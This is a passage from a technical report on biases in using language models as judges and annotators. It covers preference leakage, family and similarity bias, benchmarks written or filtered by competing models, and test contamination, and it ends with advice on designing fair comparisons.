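GPT-4o and Gemini each judged a comparison on AlpacaEval between a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's output and a model trained on Gemini's. GPT-4o's student had a win rate of 55.1% when GPT-4o was the judge and 36.8% when Gemini was. Gemini's student had a win rate of 63.2% with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o. On average, a student's win rate under its own teacher was 18.4% higher, in relative terms, than its mean win rate across the two judges.

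The 18 points combine both judges' biases. If there are no ties, the formula simplifies to D / (4m(1 − m)), where D is the gap between the two judges' win rates for a student and m is the average of those two rates. For evenly matched students, the score equals the gap. If the two judges were equally biased here, each raised its own student's win rate by about nine points rather than 18. In log-odds, this is a bonus of about 0.37, almost enough to cancel the penalty of 0.4 in the earlier AlpacaEval example. For unequal students, the score exaggerates the gap. If one student wins 80% of the time on average, the same gap of 18 points gives a score of 28%.

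A difference in quality alone can't produce a positive score, because a better student would win more often with both judges. But the score doesn't show which judge is biased. If 55.1% were the correct win rate for GPT-4o's student, the whole gap would be Gemini's error.

The table gives the average over the two benchmarks, including pairs that Li and colleagues later added with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

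| Annotators of the two students | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Every pair that includes Gemini has a score above 11%, so Gemini's bias may account for much of the effect. Three people also compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their judgments, Gemini also favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

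The estimates of the size of this bias are rough. Three repeats of the experiment changed the Mistral scores by only about a point, but rewording the judges' instructions moved one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%.

### Close and distant relatives

To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests only on the Mistral models trained on GPT-4o and Gemini output. They first varied how closely the judge was related to the model that generated the training data.

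| Relation between judge and training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote the data, using the prompts it had learned from | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote the data, using new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote the data | 8.9% |
| A model from a newer series of the judge's family wrote the data | 2.8% |

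The second and third rows are the most difficult for teams trying to keep judge and training data separate. A team could train on text from a small open model, never use GPT-4o, and still produce a student that GPT-4o favours. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the team might not be able to tell whether this had happened.

The low figure in the last row may understate the bias, because the judges there, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were much weaker than the others. A weak judge's verdicts are more random, which pulls every win rate towards 50% and the score towards zero, even if the judge has the same preferences as a stronger one.

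Li and colleagues diluted the annotator's answers to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the training set, filling the rest with human-written examples or answers from a mixture of other models. The bias score rose with the annotator's share, and they found no threshold below which the bias disappeared. Smaller student models also tended to have higher scores, perhaps because a small model mostly learns the surface features that recur in every answer.

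### When the frontier model only picks the better answer

Many teams use a frontier model only as an annotator. It chooses between answers that other models wrote, and the team trains the student on those choices. Leakage was much smaller in this case than when students trained on the frontier model's own text.

Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written examples. They then sampled two answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini pick the better one, and trained the student with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the student was trained on the annotators' own answers. If both judges were equally biased, each raised its student's win rate by less than three points instead of about twelve. Putting four of an annotator's answers in the prompt as examples, without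 training on them, gave a score of −2.7%, so there was no sign of leakage.

A drop is expected, since the student never sees the annotator's own writing and learns only which of two texts it preferred. But the 5.2% comes from one base model and one pair of annotators, and rewording the judges' instructions can change a score by more than that. The students also started with the same human-written examples, which may have given them a common style. The result supports the claim that preference labels leak much less than answers do, but not the claim that they are harmless.

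Other work suggests that a student trained on a model's labels or scores can learn that model's preferences as well as the task. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained students on a teacher's answers to 5,000 questions from each of several datasets, none of them explicit opinion questions. The students moved towards the teacher's value preferences with every dataset and every student model tested. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructed a judge to love a certain animal, then had it score lists of invented words or numbers that a student had written. The student acquired the judge's liking for the animal through the scores. The judge was usually the student's own base model, which may make such transfer easier. Neither experiment tested whether a judge later favours the student for the preferences it has acquired.

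*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge's scores to train a large ranking model and an independent judge for evaluation. A smaller model learned from the large one. Under the independent judge, the small model beat the large one by 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proposed explanation is that the large model had learned the first judge's quirks, which the small one lacked the capacity to copy. If the first judge had also done the evaluation, it could have scored those quirks as skill.

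Preference leakage is hardly a concern for the team with the 50,000 chat messages, because a classifier that outputs only "harmful" or "safe" has no writing style for a judge to reward. The danger is in using the annotator's labels as the answer key. Leakage would matter if the classifier also wrote explanations and a judge scored them.

### What the judge responds to

Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. Preference leakage doesn't seem to depend on recognition. When Li and colleagues asked the three judges whether an answer came from their student, the judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When the judges saw two answers side by side, their accuracy ranged from 30% to 52%. Asking a judge whether it recognises its student's answers therefore doesn't test for leakage.

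Student models still leave detectable traces in their answers. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify which of three students had written an answer, and it was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues more broadly from such traces that models that agree may have inherited their verdict from a common teacher instead of reaching it independently.

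To find out which traces matter, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature while keeping the meaning. (Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge, because Google had withdrawn the older model.)

| Students compared | No rewriting | Style removed | Format removed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's and Gemini's | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
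| Llama's and Gemini's | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o's and Llama's | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Removing style, such as tone and sentence rhythm, nearly halved the score for the first pair but cut it by less than a quarter for the second. Part of the drop may instead come from the rewriting by Qwen, which can blur real differences in quality and give both answers Qwen's own style. The remaining score may come from content, such as which points an answer includes. That would fit the paper's finding that leakage was weakest on mathematical questions, which have a definite answer, and stronger on writing and programming.

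### Remedies

Li and colleagues tested five remedies on comparisons that people had already judged. GPT-4 was the judge, and the comparisons involved models trained on output from the GPT family, such as the early open chat models Vicuna and Alpaca. The researchers measured the gap between two error rates: how often the judge picked the favoured side when people preferred the other, and how often it made the opposite mistake. A judge that errs equally in both directions has a gap of zero.

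| Remedy | Error gap |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warn the judge against favouritism | 18.3 |
| Have the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Subtract one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration estimates the judge's bias separately for each kind of comparison, using similar examples the team has set aside, and corrects new verdicts by that amount. It was the only remedy with a large effect, and it still left about two fifths of the gap.

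It isn't clear that this test measures preference leakage. The main text of *Preference Leakage* describes pairs in which a student of GPT-4 wrote one answer, while the appendix adds that GPT-4 itself wrote the other and calls GPT-4 the target. If the appendix is right, the gap shows GPT-4 favouring its own answers over its students', which is self-preference. The failure of paraphrasing is also hard to reconcile with the rewriting experiment, where removing style reduced leakage. So contextual calibration is promising as a general correction for a biased judge, but nobody has yet shown that it removes leakage.

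### How well the finding holds up

The main experiment contains no human verdicts. Outside it, people judged only 100 questions, so each win rate based on their verdicts has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. These results are precise enough to suggest which judge is most biased, but not to measure by how much. Li and colleagues also did not include a replacement control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used for self-preference.

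Li and colleagues have only thin evidence from real leaderboards. They compared the ranks of about 40 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with their ranks on LMArena, the current name of Chatbot Arena. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. Li and colleagues conclude from this that leakage does more damage than self-preference. But the Vicuna average comes from a total of only four places across three models, and any two leaderboards will rank some models a place apart.

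All four annotators also date from 2024, and newer models may write more alike or judge more carefully. No one has directly replicated the experiment with current frontier models, and results from similar newer tests are mixed.

*ConceptMix++* (2025) looked for leakage and found none. It tests image generators with prompts that a model has improved step by step, and GPT-4o both guided the improvement and scored the images. When InternVL3-8B guided the improvement instead, GPT-4o's scores were nearly identical. This is reassuring for that benchmark but weak evidence about chat models. The image generators did not train on anything GPT-4o wrote, so its style had little chance to reach the images.

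### Judges and their model families

Family bias is easier to study than leakage because a model's developer is public knowledge, while its training data usually isn't. It is also easy to measure wrongly, as *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows. In that study, judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from the same four families on 194 prompts, in both presentation orders. No judge saw its own answers.

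A judge's bias towards its own model family can be measured by comparing its support for that family's answers with the support other judges give the same answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, while the other three gave them 54.4%. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from their own judge. Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama 3.4. Comparing one judge's support for different families is less reliable because it mixes bias with answer quality. The Yi judge gave the other families 50.1% on average and the Qwen judge gave them 46.0%, which makes Yi look unbiased and Qwen heavily biased, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

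Awuni and colleagues then tested whether answer quality could explain the lift. Two people agreed on the better answer in 266 of 400 comparisons, and adding their verdicts to the statistical model left the family effect essentially unchanged. However, the judges matched the human verdicts only 57% of the time, and more than half of their verdicts flipped when the answers swapped places, so stronger judges might behave differently.

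Judges may favour text from their own family partly because it is familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, word for word, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues warn that this figure is not the share of the effect caused by predictability. A student trained on the judge's answers would presumably also write text that is predictable to the judge, so the same mechanism could contribute to both family bias and preference leakage.

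Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used many more human ratings. Three trained raters scored each of 5,364 answers from nine models, and the same nine models then rated all the answers. The statistical model behind the analysis is:

judge's rating = judge's usual level + slope × human rating + bonus for own answers + bonus for the family's answers

GPT and Claude judges gave a bonus to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the differences between leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, about the size of the bonus for a judge's own answers. Some of the measured family bonus may not be bias, because the human raters often disagreed. If their ratings capture quality imperfectly, a family that writes better answers will appear to receive a bonus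 even from a fair judge.

On code, Pombal and colleagues found much larger effects in newer models. GPT-5 wrongly passed failing code by its relative GPT-oss-120B about 12 times as often as failing code by unrelated models. When GPT-oss-120B judged GPT-5's code, the ratio was 9. As with self-preference, hard-to-spot failures may inflate these ratios. For the two Claude judges, the ratio was between 1.6 and 1.7. On medical answers, GPT-5 still favoured its relative, with a ratio of 1.4, but the Llama and Claude judges were less likely to overrate their relatives than to overrate unrelated models.

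Other recent studies found smaller effects or none. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly models' answers show certain personality traits. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the annotator lowered the Gemini models' values by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to GPT models. *CoEval* (2026), which ranks models with a panel of judges, found that dropping the judges from a tested model's own developer made no difference. A panel dilutes each judge's bias, so this is weak evidence about a single judge.

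*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also reports no consistent family advantage between its GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judges, which scored software agents built on different models. The scores for the quality of the agents' descriptions show no family bias, but the task accuracy scores could be read as showing one. Both judges rated the Gemini agent as more accurate than the GPT agent, but the gap was nearly twice as large with the Gemini judge (23 points, 0.90 against 0.67) as with the GPT judge (12 points, 0.85 against 0.73).

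### Judges of image captions

Models that read images often reuse one another's parts and training data, and their developers often publish the details. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 such models each caption 4,500 images and score all 54,000 captions, once with human reference captions and once without. They adjusted the average scores for each judge's strictness, then compared the scores different judges gave the same model's captions. A positive result means that a judge rated a model's captions higher than the other judges did. Results are in standard deviations of the judges' adjusted scores.

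All 12 models favoured their own captions. Four of them are built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, and these four also tended to favour one another. Of the 12 ratings they gave each other, 9 were positive. Only one of the 495 possible sets of four models had more positive ratings.

The LLaVA family of open models provides the closest example of preference leakage outside a laboratory. The judge LLaVA-1.5 rated two of its successors 1.40 and 1.30 units higher than other judges did. One, LLaVA-NeXT, reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that links its image and language parts. The other, LLaVA-OneVision, learned partly from image descriptions that a LLaVA-NeXT model had written. Koyama and colleagues can't separate the effects of shared data and shared parts. They also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have no documented connection.

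Like Ansari and colleagues' medical study, this method has no human ratings, so a judge that disagrees with the others could be correct. The results also cover only one-sentence captions, which leave less room for style than long answers do.

### Favouring models that make the same mistakes

Family labels can miss similarities between models from different developers, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured similarity directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce.

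It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own confidence. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products, and then averages over all questions. Chance agreement assumes that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options:

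chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. If n varies across questions, the formula uses the average of 1/(n − 1). A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always fully confident. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If both are right on 70% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on another 6%, they agree on 76%, and CAPA is 0.31. If they never picked the same wrong option, CAPA would be 0.13. CAPA is higher when models share wrong answers, a similarity that counting only correct answers would miss.

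Goel and colleagues had each model answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, first as multiple choice and then in its own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure similarity and accuracy. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong without seeing an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

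Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since capable judges resemble other capable models. After controlling for accuracy, they still found statistically significant correlations for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. The larger judges were mostly at the lower end of that range.

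The likely cause of this favouritism is the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues measured, rather than style. A judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. But the evidence is only correlational. Proving that similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less like its judge without making it worse, and Goel and colleagues know of no good way to do that.

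Similarity between a student model and its annotator also affects how much the student learns. In 180 training runs, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on data labelled by smaller ones. The students improved more when their mistakes differed from the annotator's, even after allowing for the gap in accuracy between the two. An annotator that makes different mistakes from the student therefore has an advantage as a teacher, whichever judge is used.

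Finding a judge that doesn't share a student's mistakes may be getting harder. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both sets of questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues also found. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The comparison covers only multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025. If the trend has continued, using a judge from another company still avoids the judge's preference for its own writing style, but it protects less and less against errors that all the leading models share.

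## Tests written or filtered by a model that also competes

A frontier model can bias a comparison before any system answers a question if it writes the test or influences which questions stay in it.

### When the model writes the questions

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write translation tests. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the test also scored the translations. The researchers turned the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. They define self-bias as follows:

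self-bias = a model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A negative value means that the model does better on its own test.

| Model | Rank on Gemini's test | Rank on GPT-4.1's test | Rank on Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** | −0.55 |

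Each model came first on its own test, and Claude came last on the other two. The size of the bias is less certain than its direction, because if GPT-4.1's and Gemini's tests unfairly lower Claude's rank, part of the −0.55 comes from their bias rather than Claude's.

These figures combine the effects of writing the test and judging the translations. To isolate the effect of writing, Xu and colleagues scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic metric separate from all three models. Self-bias shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. Writing the test therefore seems to explain most of GPT-4.1's advantage, about half of Gemini's and a sixth of Claude's.

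A model's own texts are easier for it to translate partly because, in a language it knows poorly, it relies on a few patterns of its own. About 22% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive, as were 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. Models also wrote easier texts when they had to supply a reference translation at the same time, apparently avoiding what they couldn't translate.

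More varied texts reduced the bias for Bemba and Aymara. With MetricX-QE as the scorer, switching from the 50 texts that most resembled a model's other texts to the 50 that resembled them least changed self-bias from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.21 to 0.05 for Claude. The original instructions had already asked for a range of topics, lengths and styles, so asking a model for variety is not enough.

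Writing the test in a language the models know well also reduced self-bias, but not for every model. When the models wrote and judged chat prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English, compared with −0.39 and −0.18 in Bemba. GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.21 in English and −0.22 in Bemba, so poor command of a language can't be the whole explanation. The bias matters most between close competitors. The same three models all produced the same ranking when they tested three weaker open models on Bemba.

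On questions with a single right answer, most of a model's advantage on its own test comes from the answer key. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of maths and language understanding, then divided each model's score on a test by the average score of all seven. On average, this ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own maths test than on a human-made one, and 0.058 higher on its own language test than on a human-made one. A model that was average on the human-made maths test would therefore score about 10% above average on its own.

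They then changed one ingredient of the test at a time. Wrong answers in the answer key, which the model repeated when it took the test, accounted for 67% of the effect in maths and 80% in language understanding. The choice of questions accounted for 18% and 11%, and the wording for the rest. They used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators to measure the effect of the choice of questions, so those figures are approximate. If people write the key, a model that wrote the questions may have only a small advantage on this kind of test. Translation and chat have no such key, so the model's habits can affect the results more.

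Yuan and colleagues also tried combining the tests. The models reworded one another's questions, compared answers before settling the answer key, and contributed fewer questions to the final test if their results were inconsistent with the others'. This raised the average correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

### Keeping only the questions a model fails

Benchmark makers often use strong models to remove easy questions, since a test on which every leading model scores above 90% can hardly distinguish between them. This filtering puts the models used for it at a disadvantage.

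Suppose models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the test's makers drop every question that A gets right. A got the remaining 300 wrong, so it scores zero. B's score depends on how many of those 300 it also got wrong. The table adds a weaker model, C, which answers half of the original questions correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Correct on the 300 kept | Score on the filtered test |
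|---|---|---|---|
| A, used as the filter | 70% | 0 | 0% |
| B, if its errors are independent of A's | 70% | 210 | 70% |
| B, if it shares 200 of A's 300 failures | 70% | 100 | 33% |
| C, with errors independent of A's | 50% | 150 | 50% |

In general, a rival's score on the filtered test is 1 − c/(1 − a), where a is the filter's accuracy and c is the share of all questions that both models get wrong. The rival's accuracy affects this score only through c. A weak model can therefore outscore a strong one if it shares fewer of the filter's errors, as C outscores B when B shares most of A's errors.

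*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 18 language models and four datasets. The researchers used each model in turn as the filter. They used simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the model's internal representations, and dropped the items that most of the classifiers got right. They then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining items.

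Stronger filters made the test harder for almost every model. On one dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, not far above chance. But the filter's base model was affected most, falling several places in the ranking in almost every case and never rising. The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter, partly because their scores were so close together that a few items could reorder them.

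Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem when people write questions to defeat a model. In two rounds of one such dataset, most models scored close to chance, while the target model scored clearly below it. All of these models are small by today's standards, but choosing questions that a model gets wrong lowers its score regardless of its size.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a test of expert knowledge, applied this kind of filter with frontier models. Contributors had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for expert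 review, and the final test has 2,500.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. They scored above zero only because a model can answer differently on a second attempt, and because of the allowance for multiple choice. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design". (These are scores from early 2025, and current models do far better.)

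Comparisons with models outside the filter are harder to interpret. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%. Some of that lead may reflect ability, but o1 had to fail most of these questions for them to be included, while o3-mini did not. Grok 2, also outside the filter, scored only 3.0% on the full test, so the questions were hard for other models too. A paper reporting that a new system beats o1 on this test has a weaker result than the scores suggest.

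Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question stays. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly and never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps the other 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, and a model that answered everything correctly would score 79%.

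*Humanity's Last Exam* provides some evidence of this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose reference answers were wrong or physically impossible. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, after audits and corrections. Neither figure shows how many of the errors the filter caused. The exam's reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so some errors would probably have got through without any filter.

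A filter can favor the models used to build it if it keeps the questions they handle well. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families refused to answer. Refusing is the desired response, so this could make those families look safer than others. *JMedEthicBench* checked for this bias and found a large gap between the filtering families and three other models, but attributes the gap to the strength of the Claude and GPT models. With only three models for comparison, it is hard to rule out some effect of the filter.

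### Dropping the items the annotator is unsure about

Researchers often discard items when the annotator reports low confidence, as McKenzie and colleagues did with GPT-4o's ratings of high-stakes conversations. This makes the answer key more accurate, but it also makes the test easier and removes cases where a better system could show its advantage.

Suppose the team with the chat messages has 1,000 test messages. The frontier model labels 800 with high confidence and 200 with low confidence, and it gets 95% of the first group and 60% of the second right. The team compares its student with a rival that is much better at borderline cases.

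| | Messages the annotator is sure about (800) | Messages it is unsure about (200) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's accuracy | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Student's accuracy | 93% | 60% | 86.4% |
| Rival's accuracy | 94% | 80% | 91.2% |

Dropping the messages the annotator is unsure about cuts the rival's lead from 4.8 points to one, even if people label the remaining 800. If the annotator's labels serve as the answer key, the lead can reverse. The annotator is confident but wrong on 40 of those 800 messages. If the student repeats 30 of these errors and the rival repeats 8, the agreement formula for two labels gives the student a score of 95.5% and the rival 91%.

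Phang and colleagues' results support the idea that items that are easy for a model are also easy for people. Human labellers consistently agreed on the items that the classifiers solved immediately, but agreement was low on those that survived a strong filter. Keeping only the items a model labels with high confidence should therefore produce a test of clear cases, while keeping only the hard ones produces a test of disputed cases, where a single correct label may not exist. Neither test represents the mix of cases that a deployed classifier would receive.

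The annotator's confidence in a label is also a poor guide to whether people would agree on it. The model can assign high confidence to a message that divides people, or low confidence to slang that any teenager would understand. The filter keeps the first message and drops the second, so it selects test items by the model's confidence rather than by human agreement.

### Memorised test items

Contamination means a model has seen test material during training. If the annotator has memorised part of a public test, its baseline score is too high, and a student that learned the task without seeing the test looks worse by comparison.

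The size of this effect depends on how much the model had left to gain. If it recalls the answers to a share m of the test and would otherwise have an accuracy of a, its score rises by m(1 − a). A model that would otherwise score 80% and has memorised a quarter of the test therefore scores 85%. A quarter is plausible, since OpenAI's report on GPT-4 found that the model's training data contained 25% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. However, a model doesn't necessarily remember everything it has seen.

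While measuring self-bias, Yuan and colleagues found that some models did relatively badly on most of the model-written tests, including those written by other models. They traced this to contamination, which had inflated those models' scores on the human-made tests used for comparison. A public human-written test may therefore not be a neutral standard for judging a model-written one.

### Reworded test items in the training data

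The annotator can also pass test material on to its student. A team that asks a frontier model to write 20,000 programming exercises may get some that closely match problems in a public benchmark. This favours the student, and a weak student gains more than a strong model would. If a student that would otherwise score 60% trains on reworded versions of 12.8% of the test questions and learns them all, its score rises to about 65%.

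That 12.8% comes from CodeAlpaca, a real dataset of 20,000 coding instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that it contained reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. One is to write a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The exercise is so common that the OpenAI model could have written it without ever seeing HumanEval, but the student gets the same advantage on the test either way.

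The usual check for contamination is a search for long runs of identical text, such as 10 or 13 consecutive words or 50 characters. It misses copies with small changes in wording. Yang and colleagues found one maths test question that reads "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" The training set from the same benchmark contains the question "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The two questions share no run of more than two words.

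To see how much this could matter, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword whole benchmarks until the standard check no longer flagged any item, then trained small open models on the reworded items. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters went from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on a set of school maths problems. A coding model of the same size went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. On samples of reworded MMLU and HumanEval items, a check for matching runs of 10 words caught none. These gains show the worst case, because the models trained on a reworded version of every test item, repeated many times for MMLU.

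Yang and colleagues check each test item by using embeddings to find the training items closest in meaning, then having a strong model such as GPT-4 judge whether any of them is the same question reworded. Their method achieved F1 scores between 0.94 and 1 on their samples. It also caught translated questions, which one of the simpler similarity searches almost always missed.

Later searches have found much more overlap. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few capable models whose data is public. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. They found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and of 76% of a set of CodeForces competition problems. No standard method of removing contamination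 caught more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. The methods combined caught 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

Their definition covers rewordings and also any training item that poses a more general task or supplies the key idea for solving the test problem. Many programmers would call some of this ordinary practice material. But the search also found that at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark that Olmo's developers had reported results on, were in the training data word for word. The developers have since corrected this.

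Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect of a realistic amount of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples match any given MBPP item, and added reworded items from half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, to the training data at that rate. Three models trained on this data scored 13 to 17 points higher on that half than the same models trained on clean data. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, which they had not seen in any form. Deleting the affected questions from the test would therefore not remove the whole advantage.

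The size of the effect varies by benchmark. In separate experiments, reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely improved performance and sometimes reduced it. The MuSR result for Olmo is less certain than the other two because the contaminated model pulled ahead of the clean one only late in training, and partly because the clean one got worse.

Newer search tools can find some of these matches in very large collections. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches for passages with similar rather than identical wording, and lists 36 benchmark items that only this search flagged, along with the results of checking them by hand. Similar wording is only one clue to overlap. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that after developers delete exact copies, training data may still contain paraphrases, fragments of solutions and text distilled from other models, all of which can point to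 the right answer.

A team can run such searches on the training data its annotator wrote, but usually not on the annotator's own training data, which most developers keep private. It can therefore find much of the contamination that favours the student, but usually not the contamination that favours the baseline. To check for contamination without the training data, Spiesberger and colleagues suggest scoring the model on a second, related benchmark and being suspicious if it gains only on the first. A gain on both is harder to interpret. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised Olmo's score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which could mean it had learned to program better or that the two benchmarks contain similar exercises.

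## Separating the jobs when a study is designed

A team can avoid most of these biases by deciding which model will do which job before it labels anything. It doesn't need a separate model for each job. Using the model that labels the data as the baseline does little harm if it doesn't also score the answers, so the team mainly has to keep it from writing the answer key, judging answers or choosing test items. The table lists the main options.

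| Design choice | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label the test without seeing model output | The annotator's mistakes no longer count as correct | Wages, and usually a smaller test | Human errors, and any bias in the choice of items |
| A model with no other job does the judging | Self-preference and most preference leakage | Possibly a weaker judge | Mistakes that both models make |
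| Two annotators, two students and two judges | Nothing directly, but it shows how large the leakage is | A second set of labels and a second student | Which judge is biased, and biases the judges share |
| People check a shared labeller on every system compared | Nothing directly, but it shows whom the errors favour | A few hundred human labels per system | Rare errors |
| A panel of judges | The quirks of any one judge | One run per judge | Mistakes that most judges make |

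### People label the test

The team with the 50,000 chat messages could let the frontier model label the 40,000 training messages and pay people to label the test messages. *Knowing Before Saying* divided the work this way for one of its two models and paid master's students 16 euros an hour to mark the test answers.

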